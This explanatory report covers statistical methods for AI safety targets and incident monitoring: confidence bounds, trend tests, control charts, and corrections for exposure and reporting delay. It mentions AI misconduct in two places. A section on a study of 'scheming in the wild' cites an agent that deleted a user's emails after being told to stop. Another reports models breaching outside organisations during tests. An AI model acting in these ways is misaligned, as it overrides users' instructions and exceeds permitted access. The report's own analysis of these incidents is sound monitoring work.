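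A developer that claims its model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence, or about 46,000 at 99%. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total for 95% confidence. The model must be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing such a test. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

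The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 300 prompts and produces 100 rewordings of each, the 30,000 trials may be little more informative than 300 independent ones, which give a bound of 1 in 100. Testers also have to notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero adverse effects, reviewers ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients were studied and for how long. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, so the claim of 1 in 10,000 needs 60,000 trials.

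An upper bound on a risk can be much higher than the risk itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients reacted to a new medical agent. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the known rate for the old agent was only 0.15%. At that old rate, 167 patients would produce no reactions 78% of the time, so the clean record is no evidence that the new agent is worse and very little evidence that it is better. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation that starts from what people already know, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later. That works well when the new product resembles the old one. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, so the predecessor's failure rate is a weaker guide, and for a dangerous new ability the cautious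 bound seems the better starting point.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule's bounds become too pessimistic when people add them up. Suppose a developer tests for ten kinds of failure, with 30,000 clean trials for each. Adding the ten bounds gives a combined risk of up to 1 in 1,000. But if the combined risk were that high, there would be almost no chance of ten clean records. The correct 95% bound on the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, the same as the bound for each kind of failure.

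Nobody can run 30,000 trials of a real disaster. Californian law, as xAI quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk from advanced AI partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or damage of more than a billion dollars, in a single incident. A developer that goes three years without such an incident can rule out, at 95% confidence, only an underlying rate above one a year. Nobody would accept a rate anywhere near that, so a few years without an incident provide almost no evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A zero target is still a reasonable way to state what a company must avoid, but evaluators need earlier indicators, such as near misses and failed safeguards, to tell whether the company is likely to meet it.

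### How to choose the level

US air-quality rules combine a fixed limit with a multi-year average. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NAAQS Table*, which lists the national air-quality standards, gives the main health limit for fine particles (PM2.5, or soot) as 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre, "annual mean, averaged over 3 years". An area with annual means of 8.2, 10.4 and 8.4 has an average of 9.0 and passes, even though the second year was above the limit. Because the rule states the statistic together with the limit, it avoids the ambiguity in the invented developer's promise.

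The three-year average could hide short periods of dangerous air, so EPA has a separate limit of 35 micrograms for 24-hour readings. EPA applies this limit to the 98th percentile of each year's readings, again averaged over three years, so roughly the worst seven days of a year can exceed it by any amount. An AI developer could likewise set one limit on its average and another on any single quarter. It should not use a percentile, because the few worst incidents matter most.

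The scientific evidence narrowed the choice of limit but didn't settle it. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA's scientific advisers all agreed the previous limit of 12.0 was inadequate. A majority favoured a limit from 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. EPA chose 9.0. The same evidence could therefore have led to a limit anywhere from 8 to 11, and whether an area at 9.5 passes depends on the limit chosen.

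AI developers appear to have no comparable body of research linking scores on a test such as MASK to the harm a model does in use. They could instead base a target on what the best developers already achieve, but that level may still be dangerous. They could also base it on their own record. If the invented developer chose 8 because it was 31% below the average of its first three years, its absolute target is really a baseline comparison, and worse results in those years would have given it a higher limit.

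The level of an absolute target is also subject to political pressure. EPA set the annual limit for fine particles at 15.0 in 2006, 12.0 in 2013 and 9.0 in 2024, always using a three-year average. An area with a steady 11 met the first two limits but fails the third. Under President Trump, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9.0, arguing among other things that the agency should have considered costs to business. Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* that the judges unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. In November the limit was still in force, according to Jones, but the official decisions on which areas violate it were not due until 2027, three years after EPA had set it. An AI developer can drop a limit from its own voluntary framework without a court's permission.

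### The size of a change

A pass/fail verdict discards most of the information in an indicator. The invented developer passes in years 5 and 7 and fails in the other six. It fails with 14 incidents in year 1 and again with 9 in year 2, despite a fall of more than a third. It passes in year 7 after the count falls from 9 to 5, but a fall to 8 would also have been enough.

Reporting only pass or fail is most dangerous below the limit, where it can hide a decline in safety. A developer whose count rises from 3 to 8 passes both times. If its underlying rate had stayed at 3, it would record 8 or more only about once in 80 years, so the rise is strong evidence that safety has deteriorated. The verdict can also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A developer that has had 9 incidents by June has already failed for the year and gains nothing under the target by preventing a tenth, while one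 with 2 incidents in early December can have six more and still pass. Publishing the count alongside the verdict restores the lost information with almost no extra work, and a penalty that grows with each incident above the limit would give the developer with 9 incidents a reason to prevent more.

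## Tests for a trend in a short, noisy series

The invented developer's yearly counts appear to be falling. It had 35 serious incidents in years 1 to 3 and 24 in years 6 to 8, a drop of 31%. The p-value of a trend test is the probability that a developer whose safety stayed the same would show a change in its counts at least that large by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, or one in twenty.

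A p-value of 0.19 means that if nothing had changed, a trend at least as strong as the observed one would appear 19% of the time. It is not the probability that nothing changed, which also depends on how plausible an improvement was to begin with. Except where noted, the p-values below are two-sided, covering both rises and falls, because the counts could have moved either way.

### Three tests on the same eight years

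The simplest test compares two periods. If the underlying rate was the same in both, each of the 59 incidents was equally likely to fall in the early years or the late ones, like 59 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 35 or more falling in the early years is then 9.6%. Doubling this to include equally large rises gives a two-sided p-value of 0.19.

This test ignores years 4 and 5, and its result depends on the grouping. Comparing the first four years with the last four (45 incidents against 30) gives 0.11. An evaluator who tries several groupings and reports the best one will find too many trends. EPA's *Statistical Analysis for Monotonic Trends* (2011), a guide for people who monitor water quality, likewise says that the date of a sudden change has to come from outside the data, such as the day a treatment began. For an AI developer, the release date of a new model would be suitable.

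The Mann-Kendall test uses every year's count without grouping the years. It compares each count with every later count, adding 1 for a rise, subtracting 1 for a fall and adding nothing for a tie.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 14 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | |
| Later years with more | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Later years with fewer | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
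| Later years with the same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The total, S, is 7 − 19 = −12. If the order of the years were random, S would average zero. Gilbert (1987), in *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, gives its variance as

Var(S) = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σ t(t − 1)(2t + 5)] / 18

where n is the number of years and t is the size of each group of tied values. The invented series has two tied pairs, the 9s and the 10s, so the variance is (1,176 − 36) / 18 = 63.3 and the standard deviation is 7.96. After moving S one step towards zero, because it can take only whole values, the result is −11 / 7.96 = −1.38 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.17. This uses a normal approximation, which is a little rough for eight values, but counting all the possible orders of eight different numbers gives 0.18.

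The test ignores the size of each difference, so one very bad year cannot dominate the result, but a fall from 14 to 5 counts no more than a fall from 10 to 9. To estimate the size of the trend, evaluators can calculate the slope between every pair of years and take the median, which here is a fall of 0.9 incidents a year. The test needs at least five yearly counts to show a significant trend at the 5% level. Four counts can come in 24 different orders, so even if they fall every year, the two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.08.

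Poisson regression makes more use of the numbers. It assumes Poisson counts and fits an underlying rate that changes by the same percentage every year:

ln λ_t = a + b·t

Here λ_t is the rate in year t, and e^b − 1 is the yearly change. For the invented series, the best fit is b = −0.078, so the estimated rate falls 7.5% a year, from 12.1 in year 1 to 7.0 in year 8. The standard error of b is 0.051, so the 95% confidence interval for the yearly change runs from −16% to +2%. The p-value is 0.13.

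None of the three tests rules out luck, but as EPA says in its guide, failing to reject the idea of no trend "does not prove that there is not a trend". The comparison of 35 with 24 is compatible with anything from a 59% fall in the underlying rate to a 15% rise, and most of that range is improvement. The eight counts are also about three times as probable under a steady fall of 7.5% a year as under a constant rate. That ratio slightly overstates the evidence for improvement, because 7.5% is the figure that best fits these same counts. Still, unless there was a good reason to expect no improvement, an improvement is more likely than not, though nobody can say precisely how large it was.

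The result also depends on when the test is run. At the end of year 7, the Poisson regression would have shown a fall of 12% a year with a p-value of 0.04, and the developer could have announced a statistically significant improvement. With the 10 incidents in year 8 included, the trend was no longer significant. If a developer runs the test every year and publishes the first significant result, each additional test increases the chance of a false positive. Evaluators should therefore fix both the year and the method of the test in advance.

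### How long a real change takes to show

The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its power. For Poisson regression, it depends on the standard error of b, which is approximately

1 / √( Σ λ_t (t − t̄)² )

where t̄ is the average year, weighted by the expected number of incidents. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true b has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. A fall of 10% a year means b = ln 0.9 = −0.105, so the standard error can be at most 0.0376 and the sum under the square root has to reach 707. If the rate starts at 10 incidents a year, the sum is 642 after eleven years and 790 after twelve, so detecting the fall takes twelve years. If the rate starts at 100, the sum is 426 after four years and 807 after five.

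| Real fall per year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years needed, starting from 10 incidents | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Years needed, starting from 100 incidents | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A developer that starts at 10 and really does cut its rate by 10% a year has only a 43% chance of a significant result after eight years, even though its rate would have more than halved by year 8. The invented developer's lack of a significant result is therefore about what one would expect from a company that was making good progress.

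A test with low power can also miss an increase in incidents. If the incident rate starts at 10 and rises by 10% a year, the test needs nine years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By the ninth year, the rate has reached 21. A regulator that waited for a significant trend would usually act after the rate had doubled. For a small developer, a finding of "no statistically significant increase in incidents" is almost useless unless the test's power is reported with it.

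### Overdispersion

Poisson regression gives standard errors that are too small when incidents cluster. If the variance of the yearly counts is twice their mean, a developer with no trend would get a significant result about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

Two common corrections are quasi-Poisson and negative binomial regression. Quasi-Poisson regression keeps the Poisson estimate of the trend but assumes that the variance is φ times the mean, so it multiplies the standard error by √φ. With φ = 2, the invented developer's interval widens from [−16%, +2%] to [−20%, +6%]. Negative binomial regression assumes that the variance is μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count. This suits incidents whose rate rises and falls because of factors that affect them all.

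The choice between quasi-Poisson and the negative binomial matters most for large counts. If both are set to give a variance of 18 at 9 incidents a year, then at 100 incidents quasi-Poisson gives 200 and the negative binomial gives about 1,200. Under quasi-Poisson, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as counts grow, but under the negative binomial it never falls below about a third of the mean. Detecting a 10% fall from 100 incidents then takes eleven years, rather than the five needed if incidents are independent. That is almost as long as for a developer with 10 independent incidents, so large counts help only if the incidents are largely independent.

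To estimate φ, evaluators can square the gap between each year's count and its fitted rate, divide by that rate, add up the results and divide the total by the number of years minus two. Under the Poisson model, the estimate should be near 1. The invented series gives 0.69, so it shows no overdispersion. But with only eight years of data this is weak evidence, because a true φ of 2 would still produce an estimate that low about 9% of the time. For a short series, it is safer to assume some overdispersion, perhaps based on similar systems, than to trust a low estimate.

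### Correlated years

All three tests also assume that the years are independent. If a bad year tends to follow a bad year, the counts will drift up or down for a while without any lasting change, and the drift can show up as a trend in a test. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, simulated series with no trend and applied a one-sided Mann-Kendall test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. With ten values, the false alarm rate was 8% when the correlation between neighbours was 0.2, and 18% when it was 0.6. Collecting more years does not solve this problem, since the rate at a correlation of 0.6 was still about 21% with a thousand values.

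Their repair is to divide the Mann-Kendall statistic by an estimate of its variability that allows for correlation, then compare the result with those from random reorderings of the same data. With ten values and a correlation of 0.6, this lowered the false alarm rate to 3.5%. But when neighbouring values tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.6, the repaired test had a false alarm rate of 19% for series of 50 values.

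Other repairs also work less well on short records. Hirsch and Slack (1984), in *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence*, adapted the Mann-Kendall test for correlated monthly data on rivers and found that it remained reliable except when the correlation was very persistent or the record was only about five years long. It also had less power than the simpler test when the data were independent. With only eight yearly counts, an estimate of the correlation between neighbouring years would have a standard error of about 0.35, too large to distinguish 0 from 0.6. An evaluator therefore has to consider how incidents arise and judge whether the years are likely to be independent. Full independence seems unlikely for a developer whose models share training data and safeguards from one year to the next.

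### Many indicators at once

Testing more indicators makes a false trend more likely, just as setting limits on more scores makes a safe model more likely to fail. An evaluator might track 37 independent numerical indicators, as many as the Future of Life Institute's index has, and test each at the 5% level. Even if nothing had changed, the evaluator would expect about two significant trends and would have an 85% chance of finding at least one, which a developer could then publicize.

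The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common correction for multiple testing, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00135. This reduces statistical power, so detecting a 10% fall from 10 incidents a year would take sixteen years instead of twelve. Evaluators can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one main indicator in advance and treating the others as leads to investigate.

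### False trends in averaged data

Testing multi-year averages instead of yearly counts can make the evidence for a trend look stronger without adding any data. The invented developer's six three-year averages fall steadily from 11.7 to 6.7 and then rise to 8.0. Of the 15 pairs, 14 fall and one rises, so S is −13 and the Mann-Kendall test gives a p-value of 0.017, a tenth of the 0.17 from the yearly counts.

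The smaller p-value is wrong because the averages overlap. Adjacent three-year averages share two years, so they have a correlation of two thirds even when the yearly counts are uncorrelated. One high year raises three averages in a row, and the test treats these as three independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose nine independent yearly values with no trend are reported as five overlapping five-year averages. Each average differs from the previous one only because one year enters and another leaves, so all five are in falling order if year 6 is lower than year 1, year 7 lower than year 2, year 8 lower than year 3 and year 9 lower than year 4. These comparisons share no years, so, ignoring ties, each has a probability of a half and all four hold 1 time in 16. Five independent values would be in falling order only 1 time in 120. Including rises, the averages form a perfect run 12.5% of the time,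 but the Mann-Kendall test, which assumes independent values, would give that run a p-value of 0.017.

The Federal Highway Administration rejected a trend-line test for judging US states' progress on road safety, but it still uses a trend line through a short, noisy series in its advice to states on forecasting targets.

Readers can make the same mistake by eye. GraphPad's *Beware of running averages and smoothed data*, a page from a maker of statistics software, plots yearly hurricane numbers that jump around, next to a nine-year running average that appears to show a clear trend. The numbers are random draws from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, so there is no real trend. Adjusting the test for the overlap between averages is hard. *On the Gaussian distribution of the Mann-Kendall tau* (2025) warns that the normal approximation behind the usual adjusted tests fails when the averaging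 window is long compared with the series, as it usually is for a safety record of eight or ten years. The simple solution is to use averages for graphs and targets, and to run the test on the yearly counts.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

An ordinary trend test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, and critics have to show otherwise. This benefits a developer with few incidents or poor records, because the test will rarely detect a change. A non-deterioration test starts instead from the assumption that safety has worsened by at least a stated margin, and the developer has to provide enough evidence to reject that. Medical researchers use the same method, called non-inferiority testing, to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

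Suppose the margin is 20%, with years 1 to 3 as the baseline. If the underlying rate had risen by 20%, each of the 59 incidents would have had a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or 54.5%, of falling in the later period. The chance of 24 or fewer later incidents would then be about 2%, so the invented developer passes at the 5% level. The counts are good evidence against a deterioration of 20% or more, even though they cannot establish an improvement.

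The developer passes because its count fell sharply. A developer whose safety had not changed, with a constant rate of 9 incidents a year, would pass only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 370 incidents in each period, which means 41 years of data before the comparison and 41 after. With a margin of 50%, it would need only about 75 incidents in each period, but that is still more than eight years of data in each, and many people would find a possible 50% increase in serious incidents hard to accept.

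Non-deterioration tests are therefore impractical for rare incidents at a single developer. They work better for evaluation scores, since testers can add questions, and for frequent minor incidents. In both cases they seem preferable to an ordinary test, because the developer controls most of the data and a shortage of it should count against the developer. The baseline should stay fixed. If each new model may be up to 20% worse than the last, three successive rises of 15% could each fall within the margin and together leave the rate 52% higher. The test also gives developers a reason to report fewer incidents, so someone else needs to check the count.

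### Control charts and CUSUM

Trend tests look for a gradual change over the whole record, so they are slow to detect a new problem. Factories have long used control charts to detect new problems sooner. An evaluator plots each new count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the acceptable rate, and investigates any count that exceeds it. With an acceptable rate of 8 incidents a year, the limit is 8 + 3√8 = 16.5, so 17 incidents would raise an alarm. If the rate stays at 8, a false alarm occurs about once in 270 years. But if the rate rises to 12, an alarm still takes ten years on average.

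A control chart is slow to detect moderate changes because it judges each year separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. Gilbert describes it as a running total of deviations from a reference value. In the version that watches for increases, the total can't fall below zero, so a long good period does not build up credit that hides a later decline:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

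Here x_t is the newest count and k is the reference value, roughly halfway between the acceptable rate and the rate the evaluator wants to detect. For rates of 8 and 12, k is 10. The evaluator also chooses an alarm level, in this example 7.

In years 1 to 8, the invented developer's CUSUM is 4, 3, 5, 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The early bad years bring it close to the alarm level but not over it. Suppose the developer's underlying rate then rises to 12 incidents a year, and the next four years have 12, 13, 11 and 14 incidents.

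| Year | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 10 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Count minus 10 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The alarm comes in year 12, although no single count reaches the control chart's limit. A Mann-Kendall test on all twelve years gives S = +12 and a p-value of 0.45, because the earlier fall and the later rise largely cancel out. Someone relying on the trend test would miss the later rise.

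With these settings, the CUSUM takes about four years on average to detect a rise from 8 to 12 incidents, compared with ten for the control chart. It is faster partly because it gives more false alarms, roughly one every 90 years instead of one every 270. The CUSUM is faster even after allowing for this. A control chart that raises an alarm at 16 incidents would give a false alarm about every 120 years and still take more than six years to detect the rise.

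False alarms once or twice a century are rarer than a safety regulator needs. Investigating an AI developer because of a false alarm once every ten or twenty years would be worth it to catch a deterioration sooner, so the alarm level should probably be lower than 7. Evaluators can also run a CUSUM on monthly counts, with k and the alarm level set for a month, so it can respond to a sudden jump before the year ends. Overdispersion makes false alarms more frequent, and growth in usage alone will eventually set off an alarm unless the reference value grows too.

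### A trend in reports of AI scheming

Few studies have applied formal trend tests to AI incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They collected posts on X that contained screenshots of or links to conversations with AI systems, and used a language model to score how strong the evidence was. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they found 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as an agent that deleted a user's emails after the user had told it to stop. The first 32 days had 65 incidents and the last 32 had 319, 4.9 times as many.

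A Poisson regression on the daily counts over 152 days gave b = 0.013 a day, which compounds over 30 days to e^(0.39), or growth of about 47% a month. To check whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues added controls for the daily number of posts about scheming and the daily number of negative posts about AI. The coefficient fell to 0.008 a day, or about 27% a month. Posting volume therefore accounts for more than a third of the daily growth rate, but the remaining trend had a p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

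The paper does check for overdispersion, and it estimates φ at 1.80. A negative binomial version of the regression raised the p-value to 0.006, which is still significant but about ten million times larger than the Poisson figure, so the Poisson model greatly overstated the evidence. The increase is also larger than a φ of 1.80 would suggest, since a quasi-Poisson correction would give a p-value of about 0.000004. The negative binomial model must have allowed for much more variation on busy days, but the paper gives neither the refitted coefficient nor the value of α, so readers can't judge which correction is closer to the truth.

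The study handles clustering less well. It merged repeated reports of the same event, reducing 895 posts to 698 incidents. In one case, it merged 112 posts about a single agent deleting emails. But separate incidents can also share a cause. If a new coding agent tends to delete files, many users will report different losses in the same few weeks, and these will still count as separate incidents after merging. Several widely used agents came out during the study, so this kind of clustering seems likely. The regressions treat the days as independent, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report no correction for correlation between them.

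If the correlation between one day and the next is ρ and fades steadily over longer gaps, the variance of a slow trend estimate grows by a factor of roughly (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). A correlation of about 0.33 would then be enough to raise the negative binomial p-value from 0.006 to above 0.05. For the quasi-Poisson p-value, it would take a correlation of about 0.7.

Chance is a poor explanation for the raw increase from 65 to 319, even with considerable clustering. The evidence that incidents grew faster than posting volume is weaker than the published p-values suggest, though it probably still holds. Neither result establishes that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could come from wider use of AI agents or from changes in what people report, and no trend test can separate these explanations without data on how much people used the agents.

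## Incident counts: exposure, reporting and delay

An incident count can rise or fall without any change in how dangerous the systems are, because it is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

The middle term is what most people mean by safety. The invented developer's usage was constant, and its records were complete. Without those assumptions, its average of 8.0 for years 6 to 8 could have had very different causes. Suppose that in years 1 to 3 people had 9 million conversations a year with its system, each million led to 2.6 serious incidents, and the developer recorded half of those incidents. This gives the baseline of 11.7 recorded incidents a year.

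| What changed by years 6 to 8 | Conversations (millions) | Incidents per million | Share recorded | Recorded | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, years 1 to 3 | 9 | 2.6 | 50% | 11.7 | 23 |
| Safer system | 9 | 1.8 | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| Less use | 6.2 | 2.6 | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| Poorer records | 9 | 2.6 | 34% | 8 | 23 |
| More use, less safe, much poorer records | 18 | 3.0 | 15% | 8 | 54 |

In all four later cases, the developer meets its target on a three-year average and can report a 31% improvement on its baseline, even though real incidents have more than doubled in the last case. Averaging over more years would only estimate the product of the three terms more precisely, and an absolute target only compares that product with a fixed number, so neither can separate the terms.

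### The rise from 233 to 362

The best-known public count, from the AI Incident Database, rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a rise far larger than Poisson noise would explain. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the variance of the counts were about seven times their mean.

Whether it is that large depends on what one counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance of 12 to 14 times the mean for data from this database, but only 1.2 times the mean for the database's autonomous vehicle incidents. The higher figure seems to come from counting media reports by publication date, and the lower one from counting incidents by the date they occurred. One famous crash can lead to dozens of articles, so reports cluster far more than incidents do. The yearly totals count incidents, so noise is still a poor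 explanation for the rise.

The increase still does not show that AI systems became more dangerous. If use doubled and the database recorded the same share of incidents, harm per use fell by 22%. The count could also have risen because the database recorded a larger share of incidents, while use and harm per use stayed the same.

The share of harms that a public database records can change easily. Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps involved. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. The shares that get through each step multiply, so if 70% of harms get through each of the six, the database records 12% of them. If 75% get through each step, it records 18%. That raises the count by half, nearly as much as the rise from 233 to 362, even though the systems and their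 use have not changed.

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. The database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues wrote around the middle of 2026. That increase of 260 in roughly eight months suggests a pace similar to 2025's, but some of the new entries will describe events from earlier years. The pace also depends on volunteers. Just 123 named contributors have supplied 84% of all submissions, so the count could fall because a few of them lost interest.

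### Dividing by usage

The obvious way to correct incident counts is to divide them by exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written largely by people in the insurance industry, does this for AI as a whole. Its incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database with lawsuits, content reports involving OpenAI and accounts that Anthropic banned. Its usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, ChatGPT messages, tokens (the units of text that models process) and business spending on models. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With any one data source left out, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

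Harm per use could have stayed constant only if the recorded share of incidents had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level within two years. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably growing, because AI failures become less newsworthy as people get used to them. That alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold drop, so harm per use probably fell, though by an uncertain amount.

A narrower comparison gives much weaker evidence. Content reports and moderation actions involving OpenAI rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only 12%. This is the only pair of figures in the paper that comes from a single company. Its bias runs in the other direction, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, but a small drop in the share of violations recorded would be enough to explain the 12% fall.

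The choice of denominator also matters. Tokens exaggerate the growth in use, because newer "reasoning" models use many more of them per answer and Google's figures include the AI text in ordinary searches. For deepfakes, nobody has a count of uses, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every two years. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had risen too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had simply grown faster than the number of incidents. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because someone who stars a program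 may use it often or never.

Exposure is easier to measure for vehicles, since miles driven are a natural measure. Mengesha and colleagues combined US federal crash reports with industry estimates of mileage. Reported crashes of autonomous vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on the share of the industry's miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, which two estimates put at 49% and 68%. Mengesha and colleagues used the average. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the first estimate and about 7.5 with the second, both below the 2024 rate.

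### News reports compared with mandatory ones

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. This let Abraham and colleagues check a news-based count, the AI Incident Database, against a much more complete one. They found 75 vehicle incidents in the database, covered by 565 media reports, over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. That is about 7 a year, slightly fewer than the invented developer has. 57% of the months had none. The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days.

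Over the 85 months compared, the monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series to allow for slow press coverage raised this to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Small counts weaken any correlation, but probably not this much. If California had about 9 collisions a month, typically varying by 5, and the press had reported a random 7% of them, the expected correlation would be around 0.4, so the press evidently does not report a random share.

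The framework's main output is a phase for each type of harm. It borrows the concept of phases from epidemic monitoring and uses six of them.

| Phase | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | None observed so far |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Stable at a high rate |
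| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing, at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent and mild |

Abraham and colleagues used the same rules to sort the months of each series into these phases. The two series were in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This comparison slightly understates how well the database matches the state data, because more than half of the database's months had no incidents and therefore belonged to a phase that the state data never entered. In the remaining months, the two series agreed about a third of the time, which is still too low to rely on.

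Cruise, the clearest example, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its robotaxis reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the state data, its collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the news-based data, the measured risk from autonomous vehicles rose over the next six months because of press coverage. The rise was within the range of chance, but an evaluator who had only the news-based data would have seen no sign that a large operator had taken its cars off the road.

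Dividing by mileage did not settle whether the cars had become safer. Over the 48 months with mileage data, there were 1.67 incidents per million miles, and the rate fell slightly (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. The data fit that reading, but they are also compatible with no change in the rate. In addition, the rate divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

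Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical procedure can recover the real pattern from the news-based data alone, and they propose that panels of experts decide which phase a harm is in. They make a stronger case for the conclusion than for the proposal. To demonstrate the proposal, they read through the incident reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion there and its withdrawal as the main changes in risk. They had also analysed the state data, so this was not a blind test. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, but someone checking a safety commitment wants to find out whether that is true.

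Under the six-phase rules, deepfake incidents since March 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues call them "endemic unmitigated" in their main results, because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Their label may be the better description, but a developer or government that wanted good news could use the same data to defend the other label.

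### Delay and media attention

Delay affects the most recent period most, and that is usually the period people want to judge. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI intruded into outside computer systems between April and June 2026, but the public learned of the intrusions only between July and September. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned tests dating back to April. A second-quarter count finalized on 30 June would have included none of the intrusions. A count by date of disclosure would have put them all in the third quarter, making the second quarter look safer than it was and the third look more dangerous.

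Epidemiologists correct for delay by nowcasting, which means estimating how many cases have already happened but are not yet in the records. If F(d) is the share of incidents that become known within d days, then for incidents that happened d days ago

estimated incidents = incidents known so far / F(d)

Abraham and colleagues fitted the delays in the vehicle case with a log-normal curve, in which most delays are short and a few are extremely long. Their parameters imply a median delay of about 17 days, a tenth of the mean. About 59% of incidents would be known after 30 days, 74% after 90 days and 82% after half a year.

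If the invented developer's incidents came to light at this speed, about 78% of those in a calendar year would be known on 31 December. About 8 of its 10 incidents in year 8 would be known by then, and it would seem to have met its target. By the end of the following June, about 9 would be known, and it would be seen to have missed the target. A commitment about a year's incidents therefore needs a fixed date for the count, preferably several months after the year ends.

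Nowcasting also magnifies noise. In the deepfake case, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by as much as five, so a single recorded incident could count as five. The method assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but they have shortened sharply. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to reach the database, while the median delay since 2021 has been one day. Applying the old delays to recent months would have produced a large overestimate of the number of incidents.

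Media attention is harder to correct for than delay. Abraham and colleagues added Google searches for "deepfake" to a regression to remove the part of the count that reflects public interest. For the same exposure, a month with searches one standard deviation above average had 88% more incidents, although the p-value was 0.12. Even a firm association would be ambiguous, because serious incidents make people search. Subtracting the effect of searches therefore also removes some of the real harm from the count.

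### Whether harm grows faster than use

Mengesha and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether harm grew faster or slower than exposure between two periods. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what time. The trends in harm and exposure together then give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
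|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels describe only the direction of change. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" while the number of people it affects grows, as long as use grows faster. The method also compares two whole periods, so it would miss a sharp rise that reversed within one of them.

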